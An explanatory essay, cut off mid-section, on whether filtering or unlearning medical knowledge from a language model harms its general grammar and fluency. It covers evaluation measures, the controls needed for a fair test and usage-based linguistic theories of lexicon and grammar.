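# Why removing a knowledge domain may damage general language competence

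## What does removing a knowledge domain from a language model mean?

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Removing a knowledge domain means building or altering the model so that it lacks one subject, such as medicine, and keeps everything else. A domain includes concepts, vocabulary and habits of writing as well as facts. In medicine, these include words like *stent* and *idiopathic* and forms of writing from the clinical note to the package leaflet. Developers mainly want to remove subjects that could help someone do serious harm. Whether they can do this without other losses, possibly including general language ability, is an open question. A model without medical knowledge should write English as well as a model with it, but models learn medicine and some of their English from the same sentences.

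### One process for facts, words and grammar

In the first and largest stage of training, a language model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023, *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*). The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then passes the error back through the model to adjust its parameters, the many numbers that determine its output. This stage has no separate lessons for grammar and medicine.

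Predicting the words in "The nurses on the night ward were giving the patient insulin" draws on both grammar and medical knowledge. After "ward", the model should predict "were" rather than "was", because the verb agrees with "nurses" and not with the nearer noun. After "giving the patient", a noun phrase should come next. To rank "insulin" above "gravel", the model needs some information about what happens on hospital wards. Training on all three predictions adjusts the same parameters by the same procedure. If a developer deletes the sentence because it is medical, the model loses a little medical information, one occurrence of the word *insulin*, and one example of a verb agreeing with a distant subject. The agreement example looks easy to replace, since texts on every subject contain such verbs. It is less clear how far this holds for the rest of grammar. Usage-based linguists, who treat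 words and grammar as one system learned from use, have reasons to expect limits.

### Refusing, forgetting facts, lacking a domain

Training a model to refuse medical questions changes its responses but does not remove its medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that users can still reach the underlying knowledge with cleverly built prompts or a little further training. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) likewise hold in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that refusal alone does not establish removal.

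Removing a domain is harder to define than removing particular facts, because a domain can't be written out as a list. A list of facts might include one person's date of birth or the life story of an invented author in a test set, and little else in English seems to depend on such facts. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast discrete items of training data, such as one scientific paper on designing viruses, with patterns that a model learns across many documents, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule. A developer can find and delete the scientific paper, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue that there is no obvious way to turn the aim of removing a pattern into a concrete task for an algorithm. Medicine is an extreme case of such a pattern, because bits of it appear in novels, news reports and cookery columns.

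The motives for removal roughly match this difference. Privacy law gives people in the European Union a right to have their personal data erased, and Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, though a court later overturned the decision. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. Xu and colleagues cite both disputes as reasons for work on removal, and both concern identifiable records. Hazardous knowledge, such as what a model might tell someone building a biological weapon, need not sit in any single document. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly separates the removal of data, mostly for privacy, from the removal of capabilities. Whole domains are at stake mainly when the aim is to remove capabilities.

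The forget domain is the subject to be removed, and the retain domain is everything the model should keep. The adjacent domain is the part of the retain domain closest to the removed subject. Rathi and Radford use medicine as the forget domain and track biology as the adjacent domain. They chose medicine as a stand-in because models of the size they could afford to train are too weak to show dangerous abilities. *DETER* (2026) makes the same choice, with models of up to about a billion parameters, and warns that its trends may not extend to hazardous capabilities, other domains or larger models. That warning applies to most of what researchers know about models with medicine removed.

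### Two routes

Developers can leave the forget domain out of the training text, which is called data filtering. A classifier, usually a much smaller model, scores each document or token for medical content. The training program skips whatever scores too high, so the resulting model never learns the subject from those passages. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) targets knowledge related to biological threats, and its stated aim is a model that durably lacks this knowledge while keeping comparable general knowledge.

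Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned the subject and changes its parameters. The developer collects two samples of text, a forget set and a retain set, and adjusts the parameters to minimize a sum, which Fan and colleagues write as ℓ_f + λℓ_r. The first term is low when the model does poorly on the forget set, the second is low when it still does well on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of the second. Fan and colleagues draw their retain set from general Wikipedia text, so the formula protects performance on Wikipedia prose directly and on other kinds of writing only indirectly. Much of the literature treats a filtered model, retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, as the ideal that unlearning should approximate. Bogen and colleagues put the term "gold standard" for this ideal in quotation marks because a retrained model may still infer what the deleted documents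 contained.

### Knowing a language and knowing things

Mahowald and colleagues divide the ability to use language into formal and functional competence. Formal competence means getting the form of the language right. An English speaker who has it knows that *blick* could be an English word and *bnick* could not, says "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep", and accepts the odd phrase "a beautiful five days in New York" although "a days" is wrong. Functional competence means using language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

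The division between formal and functional competence is clear for verb endings but much less clear for word meaning. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and their combinations as formal, and general conceptual knowledge as functional. The fact that *insulin* is a noun and goes with *inject* is therefore formal, while the fact that insulin lowers blood sugar is world knowledge. The fact that insulin is a hormone is harder to place, because both a dictionary and a physiology textbook would include it. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) notes that some researchers question the separation altogether. The division is still useful for sorting test results, but it doesn't establish in advance what a model can lose separately.

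The general language competence at risk in the medicine example is mostly formal competence, meaning grammar, ordinary word use and coherent writing on any subject. Coherence fits this category slightly less well, because a writer who loses track of the situation being described will write a confusing passage even if each sentence is well formed.

### Three different losses under one name

Any loss in the retain domain that the removal causes is collateral damage. Papers on unlearning tend to report it as a loss of "utility", which is a broad term. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025), the utility tests are a general-knowledge exam, a test of truthfulness, a question-answering set and a rating of written answers for fluency and coherence. None of these measures grammar directly. Xu and colleagues separate "specificity", the preservation of unrelated information, from "utility",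 the preservation of abilities, but their "utility" still groups grammar with arithmetic.

Removing medical knowledge from a model could cause at least three kinds of loss, each with a different explanation. The model might lose grammar or fluency and start writing "the patient were". It might still write well but lose knowledge in an adjacent domain, such as how cells divide. Or it might lose something distant, such as algebra or the history of Portugal. A loss in biology may only mean that the border with medicine was hard to draw, since *infection* belongs to both subjects and a classifier has to put it somewhere. A loss in Portuguese history suggests that the method removed more than it targeted. Damage to grammar could have the same cause, but it could also occur because the model had learned part of its general language ability from medical text.

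### The measures

The most basic measure is held-out loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives "pulse" a probability of 0.5 after "the nurse checked the patient's", the loss at that point is 0.69. At a probability of 0.05 it is 3.0. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity, which is common in older papers, is the exponential of this loss. Rathi and Radford compute the loss separately on medical articles, on biology articles, and on a general set of papers from other sciences and philosophy, so even this basic measure separates damage to adjacent fields from damage to distant ones.

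The measure can hide grammatical damage because it averages over all tokens. If one token in fifty depends on a grammatical choice, and a damaged model's probability for the right form drops from 0.9 to 0.6 at those points, the average loss rises by about 0.008. A reader would notice the errors quickly, but changes in vocabulary could easily mask such a small rise. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) complain more generally in *BLiMP* that perplexity "cannot give detailed insight into these models' knowledge of grammar". In *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), models differed in perplexity without differing in grammatical accuracy.

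Their alternative, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs or BLiMP, tests grammar with pairs of nearly identical sentences, one acceptable and one not:

- These casseroles disgust Kayla.
- These casseroles disgusts Kayla.

BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, covering twelve areas of English grammar. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and the model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Some of the sentences are silly, but both sentences in a pair are equally silly, and the difference in probability still reflects the grammar. Because the pairs require almost no knowledge of the world, a model could lose all its medical knowledge and still get the same score.

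BLiMP can also miss damage to language competence. Its sentences are generated from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) finds them low in structural variety and often implausible in meaning. They average fewer than ten tokens, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), so they cannot show whether a model stays coherent over a paragraph. The average score can also hide a large loss in one area. If accuracy on one of the 67 sets fell from 100% to chance, or 50%, the average would drop by only about 0.75 percentage points. Scores may also be close to their ceiling. Mahowald and colleagues cite a model, trained on roughly as much language as a child hears, that scored 86% against 89% for people. A test on which small models nearly match people will not distinguish good from excellent command of English, and removing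 a domain may damage excellent command first.

The usual test of knowledge is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. A question in this style is "Which organ produces insulin?", with the liver, the pancreas, the kidney and the spleen as options. Guessing gives 25%. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes MMLU as a sanity check on retained ability, and many unlearning papers use it that way. The overall score is a poor guide to retained ability when the exam covers the forget domain. Rathi and Radford count six MMLU subjects as medical. If scores on those six fell from 65% to chance and nothing else changed, a plain average over subjects would drop by about four points, and all of that drop would be intended. Rathi and Radford solve this problem by splitting the exam into medicine, biology, other sciences and the rest.

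A deeper problem is that MMLU doesn't require the model to write. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) object in *Unlearning That Lasts* that scoring only selects the best of the given options, which overrates models that can no longer produce fluent text. In the extreme case, a model that answers every open question by repeating the same word may still put the most probability on the right option, such as "pancreas". Fan and colleagues also find that multiple-choice scores can hide damage to written answers. MMLU scores can therefore stay level when a model loses its fluency, and BLiMP has a similar limitation because its scores can stay level when knowledge is lost.

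Judged free text closes some of that gap. The model answers an open question, and a second language model grades the answer. Rathi and Radford's judge scores relevance, coherence and correctness separately. One answer from a medicine-filtered model begins "Dry lips can indeed be a symptom of various conditions" and goes on to list cancer and heart disease. The answer is fluent but medically wrong, and a single overall grade would not show the difference. The choice of question matters just as much, because a rambling answer about bone cysts may reflect only missing medical knowledge. Evidence about general competence has to come from questions outside the forget domain, so Rathi and Radford add a set of everyday instructions with the medical ones taken out.

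Other papers have the judge compare the altered model's answers with the original's. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), a win rate near 50% means that quality was preserved, and a rate far below that means damage. The same paper counts repeated word sequences to catch broken output that knowledge scores would miss. Judging also has limits, because the verdicts depend on helpfulness and tone as well as grammar, and they could miss a slightly narrower range of sentence patterns.

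A high "fluency" score in this literature does not necessarily mean that the output is grammatical. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) measures fluency by how varied the two- and three-word sequences in the output are. This detects a model that is stuck on one phrase, but not one that produces bad grammar. For example, "mat the on sat cat a" scores the same as "a cat sat on the mat" because neither repeats a pair of words.

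### Why a fair test removes random text too

If a model trained without medical text scores lower on BLiMP, the missing medical knowledge could be the reason, but having less text to learn from could also lower the score on its own. The filter in *DETER* removes 20% of the training corpus, and Rathi and Radford try settings from 3% to 50%.

Linguists who train models on altered text have faced this problem on a smaller scale. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied how a model learns the "a beautiful five days" pattern by removing related kinds of sentences from its training text. They worried that scores might fall "merely due to loss of content", so they trained another model on a corpus with randomly chosen text removed. They removed as many tokens as in their largest targeted removal, but kept the patterns under study. They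 also added other text from the same source to every corpus so that all the models saw the same number of tokens.

For a whole domain, the equivalent comparison uses three models: one trained on all the text, one trained with a random share removed, and one trained with the same amount of medical text removed. The gap between the first two measures the effect of having less text. Only the gap between the second and third measures the effect of losing medical text in particular. If the models scored 82, 80 and 77 on BLiMP, three points of the loss would be due to the kind of text removed. If the third model also scored 80, removing medical text would have harmed grammar no more than removing random text.

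Matching the amount of text removed in a control takes some care. In *Finding Structure in Language Models*, the altered corpora all had the same number of lines, but one had about 4% fewer tokens than the full corpus, presumably because the sentences removed from it were longer than average. If a filter hides single tokens within documents, a fair control has to hide random tokens in runs of similar length, because gaps in a sentence may do harm regardless of which tokens were hidden. Unlearning removes no training text, so the closest control is to run the same procedure for the same number of steps on a randomly drawn forget set.

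If removing medical text hurt a model's grammar more than removing a well-matched random sample did, the effect might be specific to medicine, or removing any specialised subject of that size might do the same damage. The random sample can't settle this because it mixes all kinds of text, while medical writing is a specialised register, a variety of language with its own common patterns. Removing an equal amount of legal text would help to distinguish the two explanations.

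## Why do usage-based linguists reject a separate lexicon and grammar?

Usage-based linguists think people learn words and grammatical patterns in the same way, by generalising from the sentences they hear, and that the two differ in how abstract they are rather than in kind. They therefore reject the division of language into a lexicon, which lists words with their sounds and meanings, and a grammar, which has rules for combining words into sentences. If language models had this division, a developer could in principle remove the medical words from the lexicon without affecting the grammar.

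### Words plus rules

The separation of lexicon and grammar owes much of its standing in linguistics to generative grammar, the tradition that Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s. Its rules work on categories such as noun and verb and ignore what the words mean. *The Rule Controversy* (Langacker, 1990) illustrates the extreme form with a toy grammar of two rules. One rewrites the symbol S as *ab*, and the other rewrites it as *aSb*. Applying the *aSb* rule twice and then the *ab* rule gives *aaabbb*. The grammar produces every string of *a*'s followed by an equal number of *b*'s and nothing else, so anyone can check whether a string is grammatical by counting letters. Ronald Langacker, the founder of Cognitive Grammar, admits that no serious scholar thinks English works quite like this, but milder versions are common. *Cognitive Grammar* (Langacker, 2008) describes the standard conception as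 one in which words are indivisible units inserted at the bottom of a sentence's tree diagram.

The two sides also disagree about how much speakers remember. As Croft summarises Langacker's contrast in *Lineage-based linguistics*, generative linguists assume that speakers store as little as possible and derive the rest by rule, while usage-based linguists assume that speakers store a great deal, including specific instances of patterns they also know in general form.

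The "rule/list fallacy" is Langacker's name for the assumption that speakers don't store an expression if a rule could produce it. But a person who can multiply may still remember that seven eights are fifty-six. To show how common stored expressions are in language, Langacker lists ready-made combinations from one of his own paragraphs, including "tree structures", "in particular" and "stock example". Many of them are perfectly regular, so the usual doctrine excludes them from the language. He calls this exclusion arbitrary, because nobody could speak fluently in real time without a large stock of such phrases. Experiments support him. Inbal Arnon and Neal Snider found in 2010 that people recognise common four-word phrases, such as "don't have to worry", faster than rarer ones with equally common parts, such as "don't have to wait".

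Haspelmath (2008), *Rule-List Fallacy*, quotes a message from Frederick Newmeyer, who defends an independent grammar. Newmeyer agrees that this is a fallacy but points out the converse, that even a huge stock of memorised phrases would not show that people lack rules, since they still have to analyse phrases they have never met. Haspelmath replies that the two cases aren't symmetrical, because every language needs at least a list of morphemes, the smallest meaningful units, such as *moon* and *-less*, whereas anyone who claims that it also has rules must show it. He adds that nearly all linguists think the evidence for rules is overwhelming. Recognising the fallacy therefore defeats the argument from economy for a separate grammar, but leaves open whether rules and stored phrases are the same kind of thing.

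### Patterns that are part word and part rule

Chomsky distinguished a regular core of grammar from a messy periphery of idioms, and LaPolla (2022), in *Non-Structuralist linguistics*, notes that Charles Fillmore and Paul Kay started from this division. In 1988, they and Mary Catherine O'Connor published a study of the phrase *let alone*. In "Max can't boil an egg, let alone roast a goose", *let alone* joins two phrases roughly as *and* does, but it usually needs a negative or doubtful first half, so "Max can boil an egg, let alone roast a goose" sounds odd. It also puts the two halves on a scale, so that if Max can't boil an egg, he certainly can't roast a goose. Neither the general rules of English nor the words *let* and *alone* explain these facts, so speakers must learn them together with the phrase. Yet speakers can fill the phrase's two slots with almost anything. Fillmore, Kay and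 O'Connor concluded that any description powerful enough for such cases would probably cover ordinary sentence structure as well.

Linguists in this tradition call any learned pairing of form and meaning a construction, whether it is a single word or an abstract sentence pattern. The examples below, most of them Langacker's, run from fully specific to fully abstract.

| Construction | Fixed words or parts | What the speaker fills in | Example |
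|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | all | nothing | dog |
| *moonless night* | all | nothing | a moonless night |
| *keep tabs on* someone | *keep*, *tabs*, *on* | who watches whom, and when | The police kept tabs on the activists. |
| crane one's neck | *crane*, *neck* | the person | Phil always cranes his neck. |
| striking someone on a body part | *in the* | a verb of striking, a person, a body part | She kicked him in the shin. |
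| *a* …*-less* … | *a*, *-less* | two nouns | a childless couple |
| ditransitive | none | giver, verb, recipient, thing | Sarah sold her sister the car. |

Even the idioms near the top have internal grammar. *Keep tabs on* allows "Tabs were kept by the police on all the leading activists", which separates the idiom's words. Further down, the pattern in *kick him in the shin* resembles grammar because it is open to new verbs and body parts, but it also resembles vocabulary because it accepts only certain kinds of each. Langacker finds that if neck-craning is assigned to the lexicon and the *-less* pattern to the grammar, the *kick him in the shin* pattern could go in either. He accepts that *dog* is obviously lexical and the pattern for relative clauses obviously grammatical, but denies that there is a particular point between them where lexicon stops and grammar starts.

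A defender of the separate lexicon can reply that it contains some large entries with blanks in them. This keeps the lexicon and grammar separate, but the lexicon then holds patterns for building new phrases, which were supposed to belong to the grammar.

### Can a sentence pattern have a meaning of its own?

The last row of the table has no fixed words, so any meaning it has must belong to the pattern. Adele Goldberg argued in her 1995 book *Constructions* that such patterns do have meanings. Her best-known example is "He sneezed the napkin off the table". *Sneeze* normally takes no object, and on the words-plus-rules view the meaning of movement has to come from the verb, so the lexicon needs a second sense of *sneeze*, roughly "to move something by sneezing". Goldberg thought this was implausible and circular, because the only reason to believe in the second sense is the sentence it is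 meant to explain. She instead gave the meaning "X causes Y to move along a path" to the pattern of subject, verb, object and direction. Similarly, the ditransitive pattern means a transfer of possession, which is why "Sarah baked her sister a cake" implies that the sister was supposed to get the cake, although *bake* has nothing to do with giving.

Generative linguists can explain Goldberg's napkin sentence without constructions. Ramchand (2017), in *Grammatical vs. Lexical Formatives*, describes a theory by Beth Levin and Malka Rappaport Hovav in which a verb's entry combines a template, such as "X causes Y to come to be at Z", with a constant for the specific content, such as splashing. A rule that put the sneezing constant into the causing template would produce Goldberg's sentence. The example therefore shows that "cause to move" is a reusable piece of meaning, but not whether it belongs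 to sentence patterns or to verb templates.

Some generative theories also abolish the lexicon as a separate place for rules, but they do it by extending syntax. In Distributed Morphology, as Ramchand describes it, a root such as *dog* has conceptual content but no grammatical properties, not even a part of speech. It becomes a noun only when the syntax combines it with elements such as *the*. Usage-based linguists merge words and grammar into one inventory, whereas Distributed Morphology separates the content of words from grammar more sharply than the dictionary picture did. On that view, *insulin* could lose its content without affecting any grammatical rule. Ramchand doubts that morphemes fall into two distinct classes, but she still distinguishes meaning that relates signs to each other from meaning that connects to things outside language.

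Defenders of an independent grammar also point out that nobody can predict grammatical details from meaning. English speakers say "tell me this" but avoid "explain me this", and they have to learn the difference. Langacker accepts this but denies that it makes grammar a separate component. In his view, these defenders confuse what kinds of structure a language contains with whether the behaviour of those structures is predictable. Nobody can predict the word *dog* from its meaning either, yet everyone accepts that it is a pairing of form and meaning.

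### How repetition builds a pattern

If grammar consists of constructions, speakers need some way to get from individual sentences to abstract patterns. Schmid (2014) credits Langacker with bringing the term entrenchment into linguistics in 1987. Langacker compares entrenchment to learning to tie a shoe, where practice turns a complicated sequence into a routine that needs little attention. An entrenched expression is called a unit, and a speaker can use it without assembling it afresh. Most English speakers can use *moonless* this way, but not *dollarless*.

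Speakers also extract what similar expressions have in common. From "hit him in the back", "kick him in the shin" and "poke him in the eye", they can form a pattern for striking someone on a body part. Adding "kiss her on the cheek" and "grab him by the wrist" supports a more general pattern for physical contact. Speakers remember the specific phrases alongside the general patterns. In *The Rule Controversy*, Langacker explains how this could work in a neural network, a program made of simple connected units. Each use of an expression produces an activity pattern, which he treats as a point in a space of possible patterns. It also strengthens the connections responsible, which makes nearby patterns easier to produce. After many similar expressions, the network can easily produce patterns throughout a region of the space. That region is the rule, and the network stores it in the same connections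 as the examples.

The linguist Joan Bybee distinguished token frequency, which is how often an item occurs, from type frequency, which is how many different words occur in a pattern. Suppose a child hears a thousand past-tense forms. If all thousand are *went*, the child learns *went* very well but learns nothing about how to form the past tense of *walk*. If they are a hundred different verbs ending in *-ed*, each heard ten times, the child has good reason to put *-ed* on the next new verb. High type frequency therefore makes a pattern productive, while high token frequency preserves individual forms, even irregular ones. In Bybee's examples, *kept* stays irregular because people say it so often, while the rarer *wept* competes with *weeped*.

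In the usage-based approach, abstract patterns stay attached to particular words because they grow out of them. Diessel (2015), in *Usage-based linguistics*, calls syntactic structures "lexically particular" for this reason. The classic evidence is Michael Tomasello's diary of his daughter's speech in her second year. She used some verbs in only one frame, such as "cut" plus a thing, but used "draw" in several, including drawing on something and drawing for someone. A child with a general rule for objects and prepositions should have applied it to both verbs. Tomasello concluded that she learned grammar one verb at a time and generalised later.

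Critics have two good replies. First, Charles Yang calculated in 2013 that small samples of speech look item-bound even when the speaker has a fully general rule, because most words are too rare to turn up in every frame. His calculation covered *a* and *the* with nouns rather than verbs, but the problem applies to any diary. Second, children seem to understand word order with verbs they have never heard before. In 2006 Yael Gertner, Cynthia Fisher and Julie Eisengart played 21-month-olds sentences like "The duck is gorping the bunny", and the children looked longer at the video in which the duck was the one acting. Because the verb was invented, they could hardly have learned its word order from earlier examples. So some abstract grammar appears earlier than Tomasello's account suggests, though the experiment doesn't show where it came from.

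### Words and rules in the past tense

Steven Pinker has defended a version of the division between lexicon and grammar. In his account, people store irregular forms such as *went* in an associative memory, where frequency and similarity matter, and produce regular forms such as *walked* with a rule that adds *-ed* to any verb. When a child can't recall *went* in time, the rule applies and the child says *goed*. Supporters of a single mechanism explain the same error by type frequency. They argue that once a child knows enough regular verbs, the *-ed* pattern becomes strong enough that the child applies it to irregular verbs too.

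On the single-mechanism account, errors like *goed* should depend on how many verbs a child knows. Gary Marcus, Pinker and colleagues looked for this link in transcripts of children's speech in 1992 and found none. Virginia Marchman and Elizabeth Bates did find a link in 1994, using parents' reports. Bates and Goodman (1997), in *On the Inseparability of Grammar and the Lexicon*, attribute the difference to the transcripts, which miss most of the words a child knows. In the parents' reports, errors rose faster than the number of verbs, so having more verbs to get wrong couldn't fully explain the increase. This supports the single-mechanism account on one point, but it could also fit Pinker's account, since a child might need to hear many regular verbs before working out his rule.

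Michael Ullman links the division between lexicon and grammar to two kinds of memory. In his model, declarative memory stores words along with facts and events, while procedural memory learns grammatical rules along with skills such as riding a bicycle. The model therefore implies that someone could lose a subject and its vocabulary but keep the grammar. Ullman allows that declarative memory can also store common regular phrases, which brings his view closer to Langacker's. Much of the evidence for his model comes from patients with brain damage.

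Ramchand lists further evidence for a division between content words and grammatical elements. In slips of the tongue, people swap content words with each other but not with grammatical elements. People also recognise common content words faster than rare ones, but frequency seems to make no difference for grammatical elements. These findings are consistent with Langacker's view, because he expects items near opposite ends of the continuum, such as *dog* and *the*, to behave differently. To refute him, an experiment would have to find a sharp break among the intermediate cases, such as prepositions and half-filled idioms.

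### Vocabulary and grammar in early childhood

If words and grammar form one system, children's vocabulary and grammar should grow together. Bates and Goodman report several studies that test this. One followed 27 children at 10, 13, 20 and 28 months, using home and laboratory observations and parents' reports. The researchers measured grammar by the average length of a child's utterances in morphemes, so "kitty sleeping" counts as three and "kitty is sleeping" as four. Vocabulary at 20 months correlated with utterance length at 28 months at 0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Utterance length at 20 months predicted it much less well, at 0.48. Two separate recordings of the same children at 28 months typically correlate at only 0.75 to 0.80, so the number of words a child knew eight months earlier predicted grammar about as well as a second recording would have.

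A sample of 27 is small, but a later survey of 1,800 English-speaking children gave nearly the same figure. Parents marked which of 680 words their child said and, for 37 pairs of sentences, which version sounded more like the child. Between 16 and 30 months, the correlation between vocabulary and grammar at the same age was 0.84. Vocabulary explained an extra 32.3% of the variation in grammar after the researchers accounted for age, whereas age explained only an extra 0.8% after they accounted for vocabulary.

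The relationship between vocabulary and grammar was at least as strong when *the*, *is* and other grammatical words were removed from the word list, so it did not depend on counting grammar as vocabulary. The researchers also followed another 27 children month by month and found none whose grammar ran ahead of their vocabulary, a pattern that an average over many children might have hidden. One early talker had 315 words at 17 months and one late talker had 272 at 30 months, and each had about the grammar that their vocabulary would predict. Not all language abilities are so closely linked at this age. Some younger children in the survey understood more than 200 words but said almost none.

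An Italian version of the survey, with its own words and sentence pairs, produced a very similar curve. Michael Frank and colleagues pooled parents' reports from many more languages in a 2021 book, *Variability and Consistency in Early Language Learning*, and again found vocabulary and grammar closely linked. The most informative replication may be a 2004 study of toddlers learning English and Spanish at once, in which Marchman, Carmen Martínez-Sussmann and Philip Dale found that grammar in each language depended mainly on vocabulary in that language. If a general factor such as intelligence or maturity had caused the correlation, vocabulary in either language should have predicted grammar in both about equally well.

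Bates and Goodman acknowledge that a correlation between vocabulary and grammar does not prove a shared mechanism. John Grinstead's reply, *Constraints on the computational component vs. grammar in the lexicon* (2000), identifies the key step in their argument, the inference that vocabulary and grammar grow together because no grammar exists outside the lexicon. A generative linguist can accept all the data and reject that inference, because even a separate set of rules would need words to work on, and a child who hears more English gets more evidence about both. Bates and Goodman reply that a separate grammar should start to develop independently of vocabulary once a child has perhaps 50 to 200 words, and that this does not happen up to 30 months of age. That is evidence against a grammar that needs only a small starter vocabulary. But the studies measured how many words children knew, and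 a child's first 300 words need not include any from a given subject. The studies also end well before adulthood, and a grammar that needs vocabulary to develop may not need it afterwards.

### What a word means and what people know

The points above do not imply encyclopaedic semantics, the claim that words lack short, dictionary-like meanings. Langacker argues for it with the word *bull*, which linguists have often defined as "male adult bovine". This definition leaves out bullfights, rodeos and everything else people know about bulls. It depends on a boundary between what belongs to the language and what is merely true of the animal, and Langacker objects that nobody has found a principled place to draw it.

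In Langacker's alternative, a word gives access to an open-ended body of knowledge. Some of it is so central that it comes to mind almost every time the word is used, and some comes to mind only in special contexts. For *insulin*, "hormone" or "medicine for diabetes" would be near the centre, the effect on blood sugar a little further out, and the need to keep it in a fridge further still. On this view, "insulin is a hormone" is to a degree both a fact about English and a fact about the body, which explains why it was hard to decide between the two.

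Langacker extends the argument to whole sentences. When two people are looking at a cat and one says "The bird is safe", *safe* implies a danger, and they both take it to be the cat, although nobody has mentioned one. The speaker could even continue "because it's smarter", meaning smarter than the cat. Langacker counts the cat as part of the sentence's meaning because the sentence makes no sense without it. If the speaker is also hinting that the cat is lazy, that goes beyond the sentence's meaning.

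Langacker admits that his definition of linguistic meaning is vague, but he prefers a vague account of something real to a precise account of something that may not exist. He also raises a stronger objection, that most speakers only partly know what many words mean, such as *electron*. A person who knows only that insulin is a medicine can still say "my aunt takes insulin" and be understood. On Langacker's view, this person has a less detailed meaning for the word than a doctor does, but equally good grammar.

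Encyclopaedic semantics, the view that word meaning includes world knowledge, is logically independent of the claim that words and grammar form a continuum. Distributed Morphology includes a rich store of conceptual knowledge, called the Encyclopedia, but keeps it strictly separate from syntax. Conversely, a linguist could put words and sentence patterns in a single inventory and give each only a short definition. Encyclopaedic semantics implies that a model without medical knowledge knows less of the meaning of *insulin*, and probably of *fever*. Only the continuum claim gives a reason to worry that removing this knowledge could also damage verb agreement.

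### What language models have added

Language models have made part of this dispute testable because they learn from text without a built-in dictionary or rule book. Fluent models show that a learner can produce grammatical English without starting from a division between words and rules, though they may still develop one during training. The choice of test also matters. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, a 2025 paper on evaluating language models, notes that more than half of GLUE, a once-standard benchmark, consisted of rule-based tasks, such as marking a sentence as simply acceptable or unacceptable. Researchers took weak early results on such tasks as a sign that the models had not really mastered language. If grammatical knowledge is graded, as usage-based linguists think, a model can fail tests like these and still have learned the language in roughly the way people do.

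*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on two abilities that usage-based theories attribute to speakers. One is coercion, the reinterpretation of a word to fit its surroundings, as when "drank the bottle" makes *bottle* mean its contents. The test used invented nouns to rule out memorised phrases. Four sentences presented a *glempkit* as a container that someone rinses and corks, followed by "he sipped the glempkit", where the word must mean the contents. In the competing option, a *tropmir* was a substance, and "he chipped the tropmir" turned it into a container. English allows the first shift much more readily, and two human annotators preferred it in 94% of cases. Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open model, preferred it in 85%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, in 75%. The other five models scored between 49% and 65%,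 where guessing gives 50%. The two options also contained different verbs, so a model that assigns *sipped* a higher probability than *chipped* could score well without reinterpreting anything. With that reservation, the better models seem to extend a construction to new words.

The other ability is statistical preemption, learning to avoid a form because other speakers keep using an alternative. People say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat", although "the sleeping cat" is fine. In a 2011 experiment by Jeremy Boyd and Goldberg, participants put adjectives like *asleep* before the noun 20% of the time and similar adjectives like *sleeping* 78% of the time. With invented adjectives the figures were 62% and 88%, so people extended the restriction to words they had never heard, though less strongly. GPT-5.4 followed the human pattern for real words, placing 22.5% of the *asleep* type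 and 95% of the others before the noun. For invented words such as *asneld*, the difference disappeared or reversed, at 75% and 65%. None of the seven models came close to the human gap for invented words, and four showed a difference in the opposite direction. When Bonial and colleagues asked the models directly which invented words belonged with *asleep*, they answered almost perfectly.

So the models had learned that certain familiar words don't go before a noun, and they could recognise new members of the class, but they didn't apply the restriction to those new words. Bonial and colleagues suggest that predicting the next token gives no direct signal for comparing the forms people use with equally sensible forms they never use. That can't be the whole explanation, because training does lower the probability of words that fail to appear, and the models did avoid "the asleep cat". They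 failed to generalise from single words to the class. This is a problem for anyone who treats language models as straightforward examples of usage-based learning, because the models write fluent English but don't extend this restriction the way people do.

Bonial and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues. English speakers say "the magician made the rabbit disappear" and avoid "the magician disappeared the rabbit". The study removed the *made* sentences for such verbs from the models' training text. If models learned by preemption, this should have made the wrong form more likely. It became less likely, which suggests that training on one construction had increased the probability of the other.

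## What does their theory predict when a domain is removed?

Usage-based linguists developed their theory to explain how people learn languages and how languages change. None of the works discussed here applies it to removing a subject from a learner's experience, but a prediction follows from premises they have published separately. Speakers form grammatical patterns from particular uses of language, and some of those uses occur only in writing or talk about one subject. A learner who never encounters that subject therefore has less evidence for every pattern that sentences about it share with other text.

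### From medical sentences to general patterns

The first premise is Bybee's claim in *From Usage to Grammar* that grammar is "the cognitive organization of one's experience with language". Like Langacker, she thinks patterns develop from remembered phrases. Every use therefore affects a speaker's grammar, although one new phrase makes very little difference to an adult with decades of stored language and rather more to a small child.

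*A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora* (Van Eecke and Beuls, 2026) describes a program that learns constructions one sentence at a time, from text already marked for structure and for who does what. From "Old Li Jingtang still tells visitors old war stories", it builds one construction for the verb *tell*, one for the ditransitive pattern and one for the meaning "pass along information", and links the three. The ditransitive construction doesn't contain the word *tell*, so the program can reuse it for "Let me give you an introduction". The program also counts how often each construction and link occurs.

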